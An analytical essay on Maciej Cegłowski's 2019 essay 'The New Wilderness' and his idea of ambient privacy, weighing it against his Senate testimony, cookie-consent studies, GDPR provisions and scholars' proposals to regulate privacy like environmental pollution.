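# Maciej Cegłowski's "The New Wilderness" and the idea of ambient privacy

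## What does the essay argue, and where did the argument come from?

*The New Wilderness* is an essay about online privacy that Maciej Cegłowski, a Polish-American programmer and writer, published on his website, Idle Words, on 10 June 2019. He uses the term "ambient privacy" to mean that no one monitors or records everyday life, a condition most people took for granted until recently. He argues that people cannot protect this condition through careful choices about their own data, and that governments should protect it by law, roughly as they protect the natural environment.

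Cegłowski makes his living from Pinboard, a paid bookmarking service that he founded in 2009 and still runs alone. According to his résumé, it has 12,000 active users and has made a profit every year. By December 2011 he was telling people to pay for the sites they loved, and the maker of the reading app Instapaper quoted him approvingly in *Don’t Be A Free User* (2011). There he complained only that good free projects fold. He later turned to the data that free services collect. In his talk *The Internet With a Human Face* (2014), he compared big collections of personal data to radioactive waste, which is easy to generate and almost impossible to get rid of.

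On 7 May 2019, five weeks before the essay, Cegłowski testified on data privacy before the Senate Banking Committee. In his *Opening Statement to the Senate Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee* (2019), he recalled phoning his father in Communist Poland as a child. Every few minutes, a recording interrupted to announce that the secret police were listening. He told the senators that the Polish state at least had the courtesy to say so. He also disclosed a commercial interest in the subject. In the longer written testimony, *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy* (2019), on Idle Words, he describes Pinboard as a company that competes partly on privacy and says he would benefit enormously from a law that let him make binding privacy promises.

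Much of the essay already appears in Cegłowski's written testimony. There he distinguished two meanings of "privacy", the protection of sensitive data and a sphere of life that nobody records, and called the technology giants the gravediggers of the second. But he also told the senators that the internet economy resembled the early nuclear industry, which made a dangerous by-product and did not know how to keep it safe. Better storage would address that complaint, but not his complaint in the June essay about the loss of unrecorded life.

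### The argument, step by step

Cegłowski begins with two newspaper editorials. Facebook's chief executive, Zuckerberg (2019), called for internet regulation in *The Internet needs new rules. Let's start in these four areas*, published in the Washington Post on 30 March 2019. He wanted more countries to adopt versions of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018. *Facebook chief wants 'more active' govt role regulating internet* (2019) pointed out that Facebook had long resisted government intervention. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then wrote in the New York Times that privacy could not be a "luxury good". The Weekend Leader's *Privacy is no 'luxury good', says Sundar Pichai* (2019) dates that editorial to a Tuesday, the day Cegłowski testified.

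Cegłowski observes that both newspapers served these editorials with tracking scripts, small programs in a web page that report to outside companies on who is reading it. Pichai could have learned to the second when a given reader reached his assurances about privacy. Cegłowski says that Google and Facebook take nearly two thirds of the money spent on online advertising, and that they need surveillance as much as Exxon Mobil needs to pump oil. So why are they asking for privacy laws?

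Cegłowski argues in part that the law defines "privacy" too narrowly. He writes that regulators use the word as people did in the eighteenth century, to mean protecting particular kinds of data or correspondence from unauthorised disclosure. Under this definition, a company that collects a great deal of data but leaks none of it has respected everyone's privacy. Google and Facebook do well by that standard, since nobody spends more on securing user data. Cegłowski compares them to a dragon that truthfully boasts of how well it protects its gold, when the trouble with a dragon is its appetite. He wants people to ask why there is suddenly so much data that needs protecting.

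Cegłowski defines ambient privacy as "the understanding that there is value" in keeping everyday interactions beyond the reach of monitoring, and in letting the small details of life pass "unremembered". Read strictly, this defines a belief, which could outlive the thing it is about. Two paragraphs later he calls ambient privacy a property of "the world around us", not of people or their data. That fits only if the term means the condition of being unmonitored and unremembered, and the rest of the essay needs this second sense. Monitoring and remembering are separate parts of the condition. A guard who watches a live screen monitors people without recording them, and a law that made companies delete location histories after three months would limit the record without changing the monitoring.

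Until recently, he says, the condition needed no protection because recording anything took special effort. Even East Germany, "where one in seven citizns was an informer", could not monitor everybody. The number is badly wrong. The German Federal Archives' *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* counts about 189,000 unofficial collaborators of the Stasi, the East German secret police, in 1989, or one for about every 90 citizens. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), a news report on research by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, gives the same total and rounds the ratio to one in 100. It adds that some 620,000 people informed at some point during the state's existence. One in seven of 16 million East Germans would be about 2.3 million, so even that total falls far short. These counts leave out informers who worked for the ordinary criminal police, but that group would have to be enormous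 to close the gap. Cegłowski qualified the figure with "by some estimates" in his earlier Senate testimony, but not in the essay.

The mistake does limited damage to the argument. East Germany did leave most of daily life unrecorded, and with fewer informers it must have left even more unrecorded. But if one citizen in seven had informed and the state still could not keep up, that would be good evidence that human surveillance has a limit no government could exceed. One in 90 is weaker evidence, because a government could have recruited more informers.

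Cegłowski next argues that nobody can opt out of the surveillance economy by giving up technology, just as nobody can leave the oil economy by refusing to drive. Companies build the infrastructure around users and non-users alike. Since the law treats privacy as an individual right, Americans have no way of deciding together whether they want to live in a surveillance society. Technology companies cite people's willing use of their services as proof that people don't much care about privacy. Cegłowski replies that using the prison library doesn't mean prisoners are happy to be in jail. He had been more generous in the Senate, where he granted that companies "correctly" describe their customers as having willingly traded data for services that improved their lives.

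He then considers the objection that ambient privacy may be a relic, pleasant but not essential, like a sky full of stars before electric light. He replies, only as "my own suspicion", that democracy may depend on it. When all discussion is monitored by software, in a commercial medium that works to shape people's behavior, citizens may be unable to form the consensus and shared sense of reality that self-government requires. If so, the loss is permanent, because a people that can no longer govern itself cannot vote to reverse it.

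Without this suspicion, the reply to the stargazer is only that something pleasant has gone. Yet Cegłowski gives no evidence for it, and his premise conflates monitoring, the profit motive and the shaping of behaviour. The shaping of behaviour might do all the damage. A feed that showed each citizen a different picture of events could erode a shared reality even if its owner deleted every record overnight. It is also hard to see how having a stenographer harms a town meeting.

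Others had connected privacy with democracy before Cegłowski, sometimes with different arguments. MIT Technology Review's *The Real Privacy Problem* (2013) warned that democracy was at risk and called for a civic solution instead of new privacy laws or payments for data. The law professor A. Michael Froomkin, in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015), cites a Supreme Court case, Bartnicki v. Vopper, in which the majority and dissent agreed that people who fear monitoring may keep critical ideas to themselves. Cegłowski does not use this mechanism, self-censorship, although it is easier to test than his own and depends only on monitoring.

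He then turns from democracy to environmental law, another field where he thinks technology forced people to protect something earlier generations had plenty of. Regulation cleared London's smog, not careful shopping. He thinks privacy law needs the same change of outlook, and he accuses Facebook and Google of welcoming the new privacy laws as a weapon against smaller rivals. He accepts that Pichai and Zuckerberg are sincere about privacy, but says their businesses are incompatible with what they profess. If universal surveillance stays, he says, the world will change to suit it. He writes that the decision about whether it stays "belongs to all of us, while we still have the ability to make it". The last clause makes sense only if his suspicion about democracy is right. A closing note credits two legal scholars, Dennis Hirsch in 2005 and Froomkin in 2015, with earlier versions of the environmental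 parallel.

### Face recognition at the airport

In one of Cegłowski's examples, an airport camera system recognises a traveller's face. The operator encrypts the images, keeps unauthorised people from seeing them, and removes anything that could identify anyone, which leaves nothing to object to on data privacy grounds. Cegłowski says that nobody has violated the traveller's legal rights, but that the traveller has still "lost something by the fact of being monitored". This is a loss of ambient privacy, and careful handling of the data cannot undo it because it happened when the camera recorded the traveller. He says the same of a person tagged on social media at a children's baseball game, and of a public library that installs an always-on microphone.

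This is true of the law in the United States at best. Peter Chase of the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, testified beside Cegłowski in May, and his summary of the GDPR appears in the official record, the Senate Banking Committee's *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy* (2021). Under the GDPR, organisations may collect personal data only for specified purposes, may use no more than those purposes require, and may keep it no longer than necessary. The regulation also forbids processing biometric information unless one of ten exceptions applies, so a European airport would have to find an exception before it switched the cameras on. Cegłowski's picture of a law stuck in the eighteenth century is therefore a caricature of the European rules. Part of his point still holds, because the GDPR covers only the data of an identified or identifiable person. Once an operator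 has made its data truly anonymous, those rules no longer apply, even though the traveller was still filmed.

### Reception, and the words "public good"

The essay quickly drew favorable responses. On 19 June, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier reposted its central passage in Schneier on Security's *Maciej Cegłowski on Privacy in the Information Age*. He noted that others had already treated privacy as a property of society or used pollution metaphors, but he found the framing "really cogent" and the term "ambient privacy" new. Nick Heer, in Pixel Envy's *The New Wilderness*, called the lack of laws protecting "individual and collective" privacy a failure of ethics. In Berlin, Peter Bihr told his newsletter's subscribers in *Ambient privacy & participation at the (smart) street level* that if they read one thing that day, it should be this essay. The website openDemocracy republished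 it on 2 August as "Privacy is the new wilderness we must protect". Most of the criticism came from Schneier's commenters, one of whom objected to the essay's prison library analogy, arguing that nobody forces people to use Facebook.

Readers also described privacy as a "public good", a term Cegłowski never uses in the essay. A commenter did so within an hour of Schneier's post, comparing privacy to a clean environment. WACC's *Privacy on the frontier of lawlessness* later presented the idea as Cegłowski's own thesis. He doesn't write "collective good" either, and his closest phrase is "the world around us".

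Ambient privacy fits the label "collective good" better in public than at home. A collective good is something that people in a place enjoy or lose together, so none of them can secure it by private choice. The night sky is an example, because no household can bring back the stars by switching off its own lamps. Economists commonly ask whether one person's enjoyment leaves less for others, and whether anyone can exclude people who don't pay. Ambient privacy does well on the first test, since a woman who crosses a park unrecorded leaves no less privacy for others. The result of the second test depends on where she is. She cannot buy an exemption from the cameras in the park, but she can buy some privacy at home, as Bihr did when he spent what he calls too much money on loudspeakers without microphones. Pinboard also sells a little privacy, for 11 dollars a year.

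Ambient privacy also differs from clean air in that people in the same city may have lost very different amounts of it. Smog settles on the whole city, but a police force can watch one neighbourhood closely and leave the next almost alone. It seems fair to call ambient privacy a collective good in streets, stations and schools, but less so at home.

Froomkin had suggested four years earlier, in his third footnote, that one might treat privacy "as a public good, much like environmental quality". His reason, unlike Cegłowski's, was that privacy would spare people from learning unwanted facts about others. His main text defines privacy as control over the release of information about oneself, which is close to the individual conception that Cegłowski attacks. The philosopher Véliz is closer to the essay. She calls privacy "both a personal and a collective affair" because organisations rarely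 use data about one individual at a time.

Froomkin's main argument uses another idea from economics, the externality, which is a harm or benefit that a transaction causes to people who are not party to it. Soot from a factory that dirties the neighbours' washing is an example. Froomkin argues that mass surveillance harms the people under it in this way. The idea fits the baseball game very well, because one parent makes a bargain with a social network and other people's children end up in the database. It fits the parent's own account less well, because she agreed to the bargain. Whatever she gives up about herself is therefore not an externality, unless her agreement was never real consent.

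## Can individual consent protect privacy?

Cegłowski discusses whether consent is real mainly in his written Senate testimony, *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy (Senate hearing)* (2019). He criticizes notice and consent, the rule that a company may collect data once it has told people what it does and they have agreed. He argues that people cannot refuse or find out what they are agreeing to, and that companies can infer much of what people withhold. Better rules might make refusing and understanding easier, but they would do less about inference, which would remain a problem even if every consent form were honest.

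### Refusing and understanding

Facebook is Cegłowski's main example of a service that people can't turn down. He told senators that American landlords and employers had begun demanding to see applicants' Facebook accounts, that the Border Patrol wanted to collect social media details from people entering the country, and that many schools used Facebook to reach parents. A person without an account might stand out too much. He also described ReCaptcha, Google's test for telling people from bots, which big European media sites had built into their GDPR consent forms. Visitors had to complete the test to submit the form, so they had to deal with Google before they could say whether they wanted to be tracked.

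A law against intrusive landlords would solve part of this problem, and Cegłowski conceded that a regulator might stop the ReCaptcha arrangement, but his argument rests on Google's reach. The company runs the leading browser, phone operating system and email service, as well as Europe's largest advertising network. Someone could avoid any one of these but could hardly avoid them all.

At the hearing, Senator Jon Tester asked why the law couldn't require one plain yes-or-no question at the start. According to the official hearing record, Cegłowski replied that consent includes the ability to say no, "and we really do not have that ability". Tester then asked about a rule that would let a site use data for its own purposes but not pass it on. Cegłowski agreed that this could be done and said "We would bounce back" from the enormous cost to the online economy as currently built.

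Cegłowski's evidence that people can't be informed comes from his own browsing. A weather page, visited from a European address, asked him to share data with 119 companies. Whatever visitors chose, they had to wait two minutes to see the forecast. The blogging site Tumblr listed 201 advertising partners and five privacy policies from its analytics providers. Although Cegłowski knows this industry well, after an hour of reading he still could not say what Tumblr tracked or what its partners would do with his data.

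These are one critic's anecdotes, but others had found the same thing. The legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Informed Consent* (2015), cited a calculation that reading the privacy policy of every website a person visits would take several weeks a year. He also described a British shop whose terms gave it customers' immortal souls unless they opted out. Opting out earned a £5 voucher, yet 7,500 customers did not do it.

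### What happens when people click

Researchers have since tested consent banners on a large scale. Most banners ask about cookies, which are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Advertisers can use them to recognise the visitor on other sites.

*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) used an automated browser to visit about 97,000 websites popular in Europe, chosen from traffic data for March 2023. The program read each cookie banner, pressed its buttons and recorded the cookies that followed. Among 33,431 sites whose banners had an accept button, 56.7% offered no matching reject button. Among 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4% set advertising or analytics cookies after the program pressed it. In a manual check of 500 sites, about nine in ten of the ignored refusals the program reported were real, but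 it missed 29 of 78 real cases, so its count of offending sites is more likely too low than too high. Popular sites ignored refusals more often, with 70.1% doing so in the most popular group compared with 56.1% in the group ranked around 100,000.

A newer study makes refusal look more useful. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, crawled the web from Britain in May 2026 and reached 2,061 sites, 1,058 of which showed a cookie notice. Half of those notices broke British rules, because they gave no direct way to refuse or made refusing less prominent than accepting. Sites with a notice made an average of 43.4 requests to known trackers before the visitor chose anything, 218.5 after she accepted and 44.5 after she refused. Refusing therefore prevented nearly all of the additional tracking, but did little about the tracking that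 had started before she made a choice. On 62% of the 602 sites where the crawler managed to refuse, the number of requests still rose above its starting level, though the averages suggest that the rise was usually small. Those 602 sites may also have better privacy practices than the sites where refusal failed.

These results are compatible because Bouhoula and colleagues counted a refusal as ignored if any advertising or analytics cookie followed it, even if the refusal had blocked a hundred others.

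Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, analysed 838 banners from a sample of 2,000 EU sites. They report that 44% of these sites set cookies before the visitor chose, 23% kept cookies active after a refusal, and 61% required more clicks to refuse than to accept. About 8% asked visitors for money if they refused. These figures deserve less weight because the same results include no EU banner that hides refusal on a second screen, which is hard to reconcile with the 61%.

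Most of these problems are failures of enforcement or design. A site that tracks people who said no is breaking the consent rule, which doesn't show that the rule itself is a bad idea. Pressure from regulators seems to help. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (Guo, 2026) followed 2,400 sites for nine months and found that after enforcement announcements, the share with a visible "Reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points and pre-ticked boxes became less common.

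Two experiments in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) suggest that people would not make considered choices even if every banner were fair. In the first, 228 people in Britain looked at eight invented news sites, believing that the study was about first impressions of web design. Each site opened with a request to allow tracking. The researchers varied whether "Agree" was already selected, whether it stood out in blue, and whether "Do Not Agree" was behind a "Manage options" step. People agreed 93.8% of the time, although the requests mentioned no benefit from agreeing, and most agreed even on the site that used none of these tricks. Only 4% of people ever varied their answer. Participants reported reading the whole text about one time in ten.

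The second experiment, with 255 people, used the same tricks to favour refusal instead, and agreement fell to 53.2%. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that people would choose it, and hiding "Agree" behind another step multiplied those odds by about two and a half.

That is a big gain for privacy, but not for informed choice. Participants misremembered 15.3% of their decisions in the second experiment, compared with 2.6% in the first, so many of the refusals were probably as thoughtless as the agreements. The setting was also artificial, because each site appeared for three seconds and nobody had anything at stake. Graßl and colleagues doubt that banning manipulative design would be enough, since people agreed even when the design wasn't manipulative. They suggest that people might set their choice once in the browser for every site.

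Such a setting would answer more of Cegłowski's complaint than he allows. A person must understand what 201 partners will do with her data before she can sensibly agree, but she needs to know very little to refuse them all. If the law made refusal the default and punished sites that ignored it, the Tumblr problem would mostly disappear for people who want no tracking, though it would remain for anyone tempted to agree.

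### Inference from other people's data

Jay Cline of the accounting firm PwC, who testified beside Cegłowski, offered the senators a simpler model of consent. He liked the way a phone asks one short question when someone installs an app, such as whether the app may use her contacts, and said that even his children understood it. But a contact list consists of other people's details, so even if the phone's owner understands the question and answers freely, she is also answering for everyone in her address book.

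Cegłowski credits his last argument to Zeynep Tufekci, a scholar at the University of North Carolina. Companies have so much data about whole populations, he says, that they can fill in what a person withholds, "often with astonishing accuracy". He compares that person to a missing piece in a jigsaw puzzle. Anyone who has the surrounding pieces can see the shape of the gap and guess most of the picture.

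Cegłowski imagines an algorithm that detects an anxiety disorder from someone's online purchases, and he cites a 2017 study in which software found signs of depression in people's Instagram photos before doctors had diagnosed it. In both cases the person supplied the data herself and could in principle have withheld it, so these examples make a much weaker case against consent than ones in which the data comes from somebody else.

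In an invented town, 10% of adults support a small political party. Ruth, who lives there, keeps her politics to herself and refuses to join a popular messaging app. Many of her neighbours have joined, entered which party they support and let the app read their address books. The company that runs the app finds Ruth's number in the address books of four party supporters. It knows from its other users that a supporter is three times as likely as a non-supporter to appear in any given supporter's address book.

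Before it looks at the address books, the company should put the odds that Ruth supports the party at 1 to 9, which is the 10% base rate. Each supporter who lists her multiplies those odds by three:

| Supporters who list Ruth | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

The multiplication assumes that each address book is separate evidence. If the four supporters all sing in Ruth's choir, they may have her number for reasons unrelated to politics, and their four address books might provide little more evidence than one. A careful company would also count the supporters who don't list her and the non-supporters who do. And at 90% it will be wrong about one person in ten, who has no account through which to find and correct the mistake. Still, the company has learned something about Ruth without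 her consent, even if everyone who did consent did so freely and with full understanding.

In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) argue that people sell their data too cheaply because other people's data already reveals information about them. Their simplest example has one platform and two users who are so alike that data about either reveals almost everything about the other. Information about each user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at one half, so she sells. The platform now knows nearly everything about the second user, who will accept a price close to zero because she has almost no privacy left to protect. The second user's sale also exposes the first, so the first user's price drops to almost nothing too.

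Whether this does harm depends on how much the second user values her privacy. In the model, the social gain from information about a person is the amount leaked multiplied by (1 − *v*), where *v* is the value that person places on privacy. If the second user's *v* is 1 or less, the outcome is efficient, although the platform takes most of the gain. If her *v* is 5 and the first user's is 0.5, a complete leak about both users produces (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 5) = −3.5, a large loss, and the price of her data is still close to zero.

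So a low price does not show that people place a low value on privacy. This supports Cegłowski's reply to companies that treat willing use of their services as proof that nobody minds. The model also shows that consent can fail to protect privacy even without deception, since its users know exactly what is going on and are free to refuse.

The model is limited because Acemoglu and colleagues assume the correlation between users instead of measuring it, and few people are as predictable from one neighbour as the example requires. The best outcome in their model usually still includes a good deal of data trading. They also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. This complicates Cegłowski's claim to the senators that small companies could compete "very effectively" on privacy. Even if Ruth used only such companies, the messaging app would still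 have her number.

A tax set separately for each person would solve the problem in theory, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider it impractical. They propose an intermediary that would remove whatever each user's data reveals about others before the platform receives it. Unlike anonymisation, which hides the person who shares the data, this procedure would protect everyone else and leave her exposed by her own choice.

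### The rest of the GDPR

Cegłowski is least convincing on European law. He wrote that under the GDPR "people own their data" and choose whether to share it. Peter Chase gave the same hearing a fuller account. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. An organisation may also use it to perform a contract with the person, comply with a legal obligation, protect someone's vital interests or carry out a public task set out in law. The sixth ground is the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party, so long as the interests of the person concerned do not outweigh them. People hardly own their data in any ordinary sense if others can use it on five grounds without asking. Chase said that data protection supervisors considered consent in some ways the "least useful" ground, because an organisation that relies on it has no other ground.

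However, those five grounds allow companies to use data, so they are a poor answer to a complaint about too little protection. Legitimate interests, which Chase thought the most expansive in many ways, could let a company do without Ruth's agreement. The GDPR's limits on purpose, quantity and storage time answer Cegłowski better, because they apply whatever anyone has agreed to. A messaging app may need address books to connect friends, but not to guess a stranger's politics. The GDPR's near-ban on processing biometric information also applies to information about political beliefs. The company would have to tell Ruth that it had obtained her data from other people, and she could object.

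The GDPR therefore deals with inference better on paper than Cegłowski suggests, but Ruth can't object to an estimate she has never heard of, and a regulator would have to look inside the company to find it. The banner studies are discouraging because thousands of websites ignore refusals even though anyone with the right software can catch them, and a hidden estimate is much harder to detect.

Cegłowski's account is also more accurate about web tracking, his main target, than about the GDPR as a whole. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for cookies that a service doesn't strictly need, so consent is the main legal control on advertising cookies. Bouhoula and colleagues note that a European taskforce on cookie banners has said websites cannot use legitimate interests to get around this requirement.

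Zuiderveen Borgesius wanted to keep the consent requirement and add outright prohibitions. His proposal predates the GDPR but still answers Cegłowski well, because a ban works even if people can't refuse tracking, don't read what they agree to, and have friends who reveal information about them. He suggested that lawmakers consider banning tracking for targeted advertising on all public-sector websites, and banning the use of health data for such advertising even when people explicitly agree. He also opposed leaving collection mostly free and regulating only how companies use data, because people who suspect they are being watched may change their behaviour as soon as collection starts. The difficulty is deciding what a ban should cover. He asked whether a ban on using health data should include a person's daily visits to a website with gluten-free recipes, and left the question open.

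## Should privacy be regulated as the environment is?

Cegłowski looks to environmental law for a way to protect privacy without relying on consent. In *The New Wilderness*, he compares ambient privacy to clean air and wild land. He says that technology made both scarce, that consumers could not save them by shopping carefully, and that governments protected them by banning some technologies and ways of earning money.

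Cegłowski writes that President Lincoln established the first national park at Yosemite in 1864. In fact, the act Lincoln signed gave Yosemite Valley to California to keep for public use, and Congress created the first national park at Yellowstone in 1872. The error hardly matters, because both laws set aside land that earlier generations had seen no need to protect.

Cegłowski also states as fact that leaded petrol raised violent crime around the world for fifty years. Researchers dispute how large that effect was. The case for regulation survives, because lead poisons children and that is reason enough to keep it out of petrol. But the lead claim is much closer than London's smog, which anyone could see, to what Cegłowski fears from surveillance: an exposure that people don't notice and that changes how a whole society behaves. Scientists can measure lead in blood and count murders, yet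 they still argue about lead and crime, so it will be very hard to prove that monitoring damages democracy.

His history also mixes two kinds of law. The Wilderness Act of 1964 keeps certain places largely free of human activity, while pollution laws limit what factories and cars may emit wherever they are. A privacy law modeled on the Wilderness Act might ban recording in refuges such as schools and libraries, while one modeled on pollution laws would limit recording in general. The essay's title suggests refuges, but Cegłowski objects to surveillance that follows people everywhere, and a few refuges wouldn't do much to reduce it.

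### Smokestacks and impact statements

Two legal scholars drew the parallel before Cegłowski. Hirsch (2006), in *Is Privacy Regulation the Environmental Law of the Information Age?*, argues that data businesses harm privacy much as smokestack industries harm the environment. He thinks both cases involve externalities and the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking a little more. But he thinks data businesses change too fast for the rigid commands of early environmental law, so he prefers flexible tools such as covenants, which a regulator negotiates with the companies it oversees. He would also fight spam with a charge modelled on pollution fees.

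Froomkin accepts the comparison with pollution but doubts some of these tools. He cites research suggesting that the US Environmental Protection Agency may have faced more lawsuits when it negotiated rules with interested parties. He also rejects the account of the commons in a companion article, Hirsch's *Protecting the Inner Environment* (2006), where the shared resource is people's trust that others will respect their privacy. Froomkin thinks such trust is very optimistic. When a camera on a skyscraper films a stranger, he says, one party simply harms another. He sees something closer to a tragedy of the commons when people post pictures of each other to collect "likes".

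Froomkin's own model is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. An agency first checks whether a project belongs to an exempt class. If not, it makes a short assessment and can stop there if it finds no significant impact, often because the developer has promised to reduce the damage. Perhaps one assessment in a hundred leads to a full environmental impact statement. If that statement is inadequate, opponents can sue and a court can order the agency to redo it, which may delay the project for a long time. The court cannot block a project just because it is harmful, since the act, in the Supreme Court's words, prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

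Froomkin proposes Privacy Impact Notices, similar to environmental impact statements, for large public or private projects that collect identifiable data about people in or through public places. Journalism, tourists' snapshots, recordings of officials at work, a householder's own cameras and collection with meaningful consent would be exempt. Other projects would get a preliminary study, and those that still threatened privacy after reasonable precautions would need a full public notice. People could sue over an inadequate notice, as they can over an inadequate environmental statement. The notices would expire after perhaps five years, because an old camera becomes more intrusive as storage gets cheaper and face recognition improves. Americans generally need no permit to collect data, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover private companies.

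One of Froomkin's examples is the clothing chain Nordstrom, which tracked shoppers through their phones and put up small signs telling anyone who objected to turn their phone off. Under his scheme, the signs would not count as consent, and Nordstrom could not claim an exemption for private property because its shops are open to the public. It could avoid a full notice by replacing the phones' identifying numbers with random ones. To keep or sell the raw data, it would have to publish a report explaining what it was doing. In reality, Nordstrom dropped the tracking within days of the public finding out.

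Froomkin expects companies to object that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives them a right to gather information. He replies that courts already allow cities to require permits for parades, and that his rule would depend on the technology used or the number of people recorded, not on the subject.

He also expects critics to say that environmental impact statements are bloated and slow and cannot stop a harmful project. He concedes much of this, but says the law is meant to impose some burden, since developers may design a cleaner project to avoid a full statement. Because so little is known about privacy harms, he would accept some unnecessary paperwork.

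The last objection Froomkin considers is that nobody reads notices. He agrees that hardly anyone would read these, but he is counting on journalists and campaigners to read them for everyone else. After a local newspaper revealed that Seattle police had installed a wireless network that could follow every phone downtown, the police said they would switch it off. Within hours of a news report, New York's city government promised to remove trackers from phone booths.

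Another of his examples is less encouraging. In February 2014 the Department of Homeland Security cancelled a plan for a national licence plate tracking system a day after the Washington Post reported it. Two days later, the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that the database already existed and that the department had cancelled only a better way of searching it. Froomkin thinks an early notice might have prevented the database. He may be right, but publicity seems to work best against surveillance that surprises people, and few are now surprised that Google and Facebook track them.

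Cegłowski thinks some surveillance should be illegal however well it is described, whereas Froomkin's Privacy Impact Notices would allow an organisation to carry out any surveillance that it had described properly. Froomkin's scheme would also do little about online advertising, because he sees no obvious way to require permits for online data collection without damaging the internet and violating the First Amendment, and he would exempt some collection that a contract clearly explains. The two may disagree more about the first step than about the eventual goal, since Froomkin hopes that his notices will provide the evidence for stricter rules. Cegłowski says that some ways of earning money must be off limits, but his essay never specifies which kinds of data collection he would ban.

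### Where data differs from smoke

An inspector can take a water sample downstream of a factory without the owner's help. Hirsch suggested to Froomkin that data is just as easy to measure, because one can count the records leaked in a breach. Froomkin answered that outsiders can see only some data collection and none of the storage or combining that follows. He also knew of no privacy equivalent to the estimates of how much ill health air pollution causes.

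A dose of a chemical also does the same damage no matter who released it, whereas the harm from a location record depends heavily on who obtains it and why. Froomkin replies that being watched is itself a harm, as Cegłowski says of the traveller at the airport. If so, the harm is even harder to measure, because it leaves no trace in the data. This difficulty is a serious problem for a tax on surveillance or a legal limit on its total amount, but a smaller one for a ban or a deletion deadline, since a legislature can forbid microphones in libraries without having a way to measure privacy.

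American free speech law is a bigger obstacle. The First Amendment does not protect a factory owner's emission of smoke, but it may protect a company that gathers or sells information. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of what individual doctors prescribed. Companies that photograph licence plates have sued Arkansas and Utah over laws against the practice. In Bartnicki v. Vopper, the court protected a radio broadcaster who had aired an illegally recorded phone call, because he had not made the recording and the call was of public importance. Froomkin concludes that regulation should come before anyone collects personal data, since the law can do little after a leak. Cegłowski's essay does not discuss the First Amendment, although any American ban on collection would have to comply with it.

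Data is also useful, unlike smoke. Adam Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues in *Privacy Law's Precautionary Principle Problem* (2014) that privacy advocates treat new technology as guilty until proven innocent. Edith Ramirez, who headed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had said that information nobody collects can't be misused. Thierer replied that nobody can build anything useful with it either. He says companies created traffic services, spam filters and translation tools by discovering new uses for data they had already collected.

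Thierer wants regulators to weigh costs against benefits, as the FTC promised to do in 1980 when it explained what counts as an unfair business practice. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that its benefits don't outweigh and that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. As evidence of benefits, he cites a study that credited data-driven marketing with $156 billion in revenue and more than 675,000 American jobs in 2012. He warns that privacy rules could make free services expensive or put an end to them. He would rather rely on education, social pressure and self-regulation.

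Thierer is right that refusing to collect data has a downside, which Cegłowski barely addresses in the essay. But Thierer's figures are weaker evidence than he suggests. The Direct Marketing Association commissioned the study, and revenue is a poor measure of benefit, since some of the money would otherwise have been spent on other kinds of advertising. In his Senate testimony, published on Idle Words, Cegłowski pointed out that the New York Times stopped using advertising networks in Europe, sold ads there directly, and saw its advertising revenue rise. But the Times is one very famous newspaper, and a small website might not find advertisers on its own.

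Froomkin was not answering Thierer, but his article contains a better reply. He says that companies and governments have every reason to measure and publicise the benefits of surveillance, while the costs are poorly understood and hard to put in dollars. If regulators wait until they can compare the two properly, surveillance will continue by default. He argues that regulators may need only to know that the net effect is harmful and believe that the harm is substantial. Thierer would say that privacy advocates have failed to show this. But the FTC's test also depends on whether consumers could have avoided the injury, and people have a good case that they could not when websites ignore their refusals or friends hand over their details.

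Cegłowski also makes the past sound more private than it was. He calls ambient privacy "a simple fact of life" until recently, but in a village where everyone knew everyone, neighbours might notice who visited whom and who missed church. They kept no permanent record, so his claim is much more accurate about recording than about monitoring. He told the Senate that even people in a police state used to enjoy "more freedom from monitoring than we do". He may be right about how much was observed, but an East German could go to prison because of one informer's report, while most of what an advertising network records about a person leads to an advertisement. Froomkin recalls that in the 1960s the FBI looked for embarrassing information about the government's political opponents, who did not have much ambient privacy even before smartphones.

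None of this makes the change imaginary. The village gossip could not search forty years of everyone's movements.

### The rules Cegłowski proposed

The essay contains no draft law, but Cegłowski had already given the Senate several proposals. The most important was an expiry date for behavioural data, meaning incidental records such as where people go and what they click on. He argued that companies can't keep large collections of data secure for ever, so they should hold less for a shorter time. He noted that Google had just announced a setting that would delete users' location history after three or 18 months, and he wanted such limits to apply to the whole industry. Because Google's setting was optional, it showed only that the company could do without some users' old data.

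He also wanted people to be able to download and correct the information that data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, supply about them. Americans already have similar rights over their credit reports. He wanted a way for companies to make legally binding privacy promises, such as a pledge to allow no outside tracking on a website. Companies that broke these promises would face stiff fines, and fraud would bring criminal liability. He said companies made their privacy promises in terms of service, which they could usually change whenever they liked.

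These proposals are much milder than the essay, and none of them bans any collection. An expiry date would bring back some of the forgetting that Cegłowski misses, but the cameras would keep running. Binding promises would help people choose between companies, and he compared customers who might pay extra for privacy to people who pay more for organic fruit. Buying organic fruit is a way of voting with one's wallet, but in June he wrote that no one could have cleaned up pollution by telling people "to vote with their wallet".

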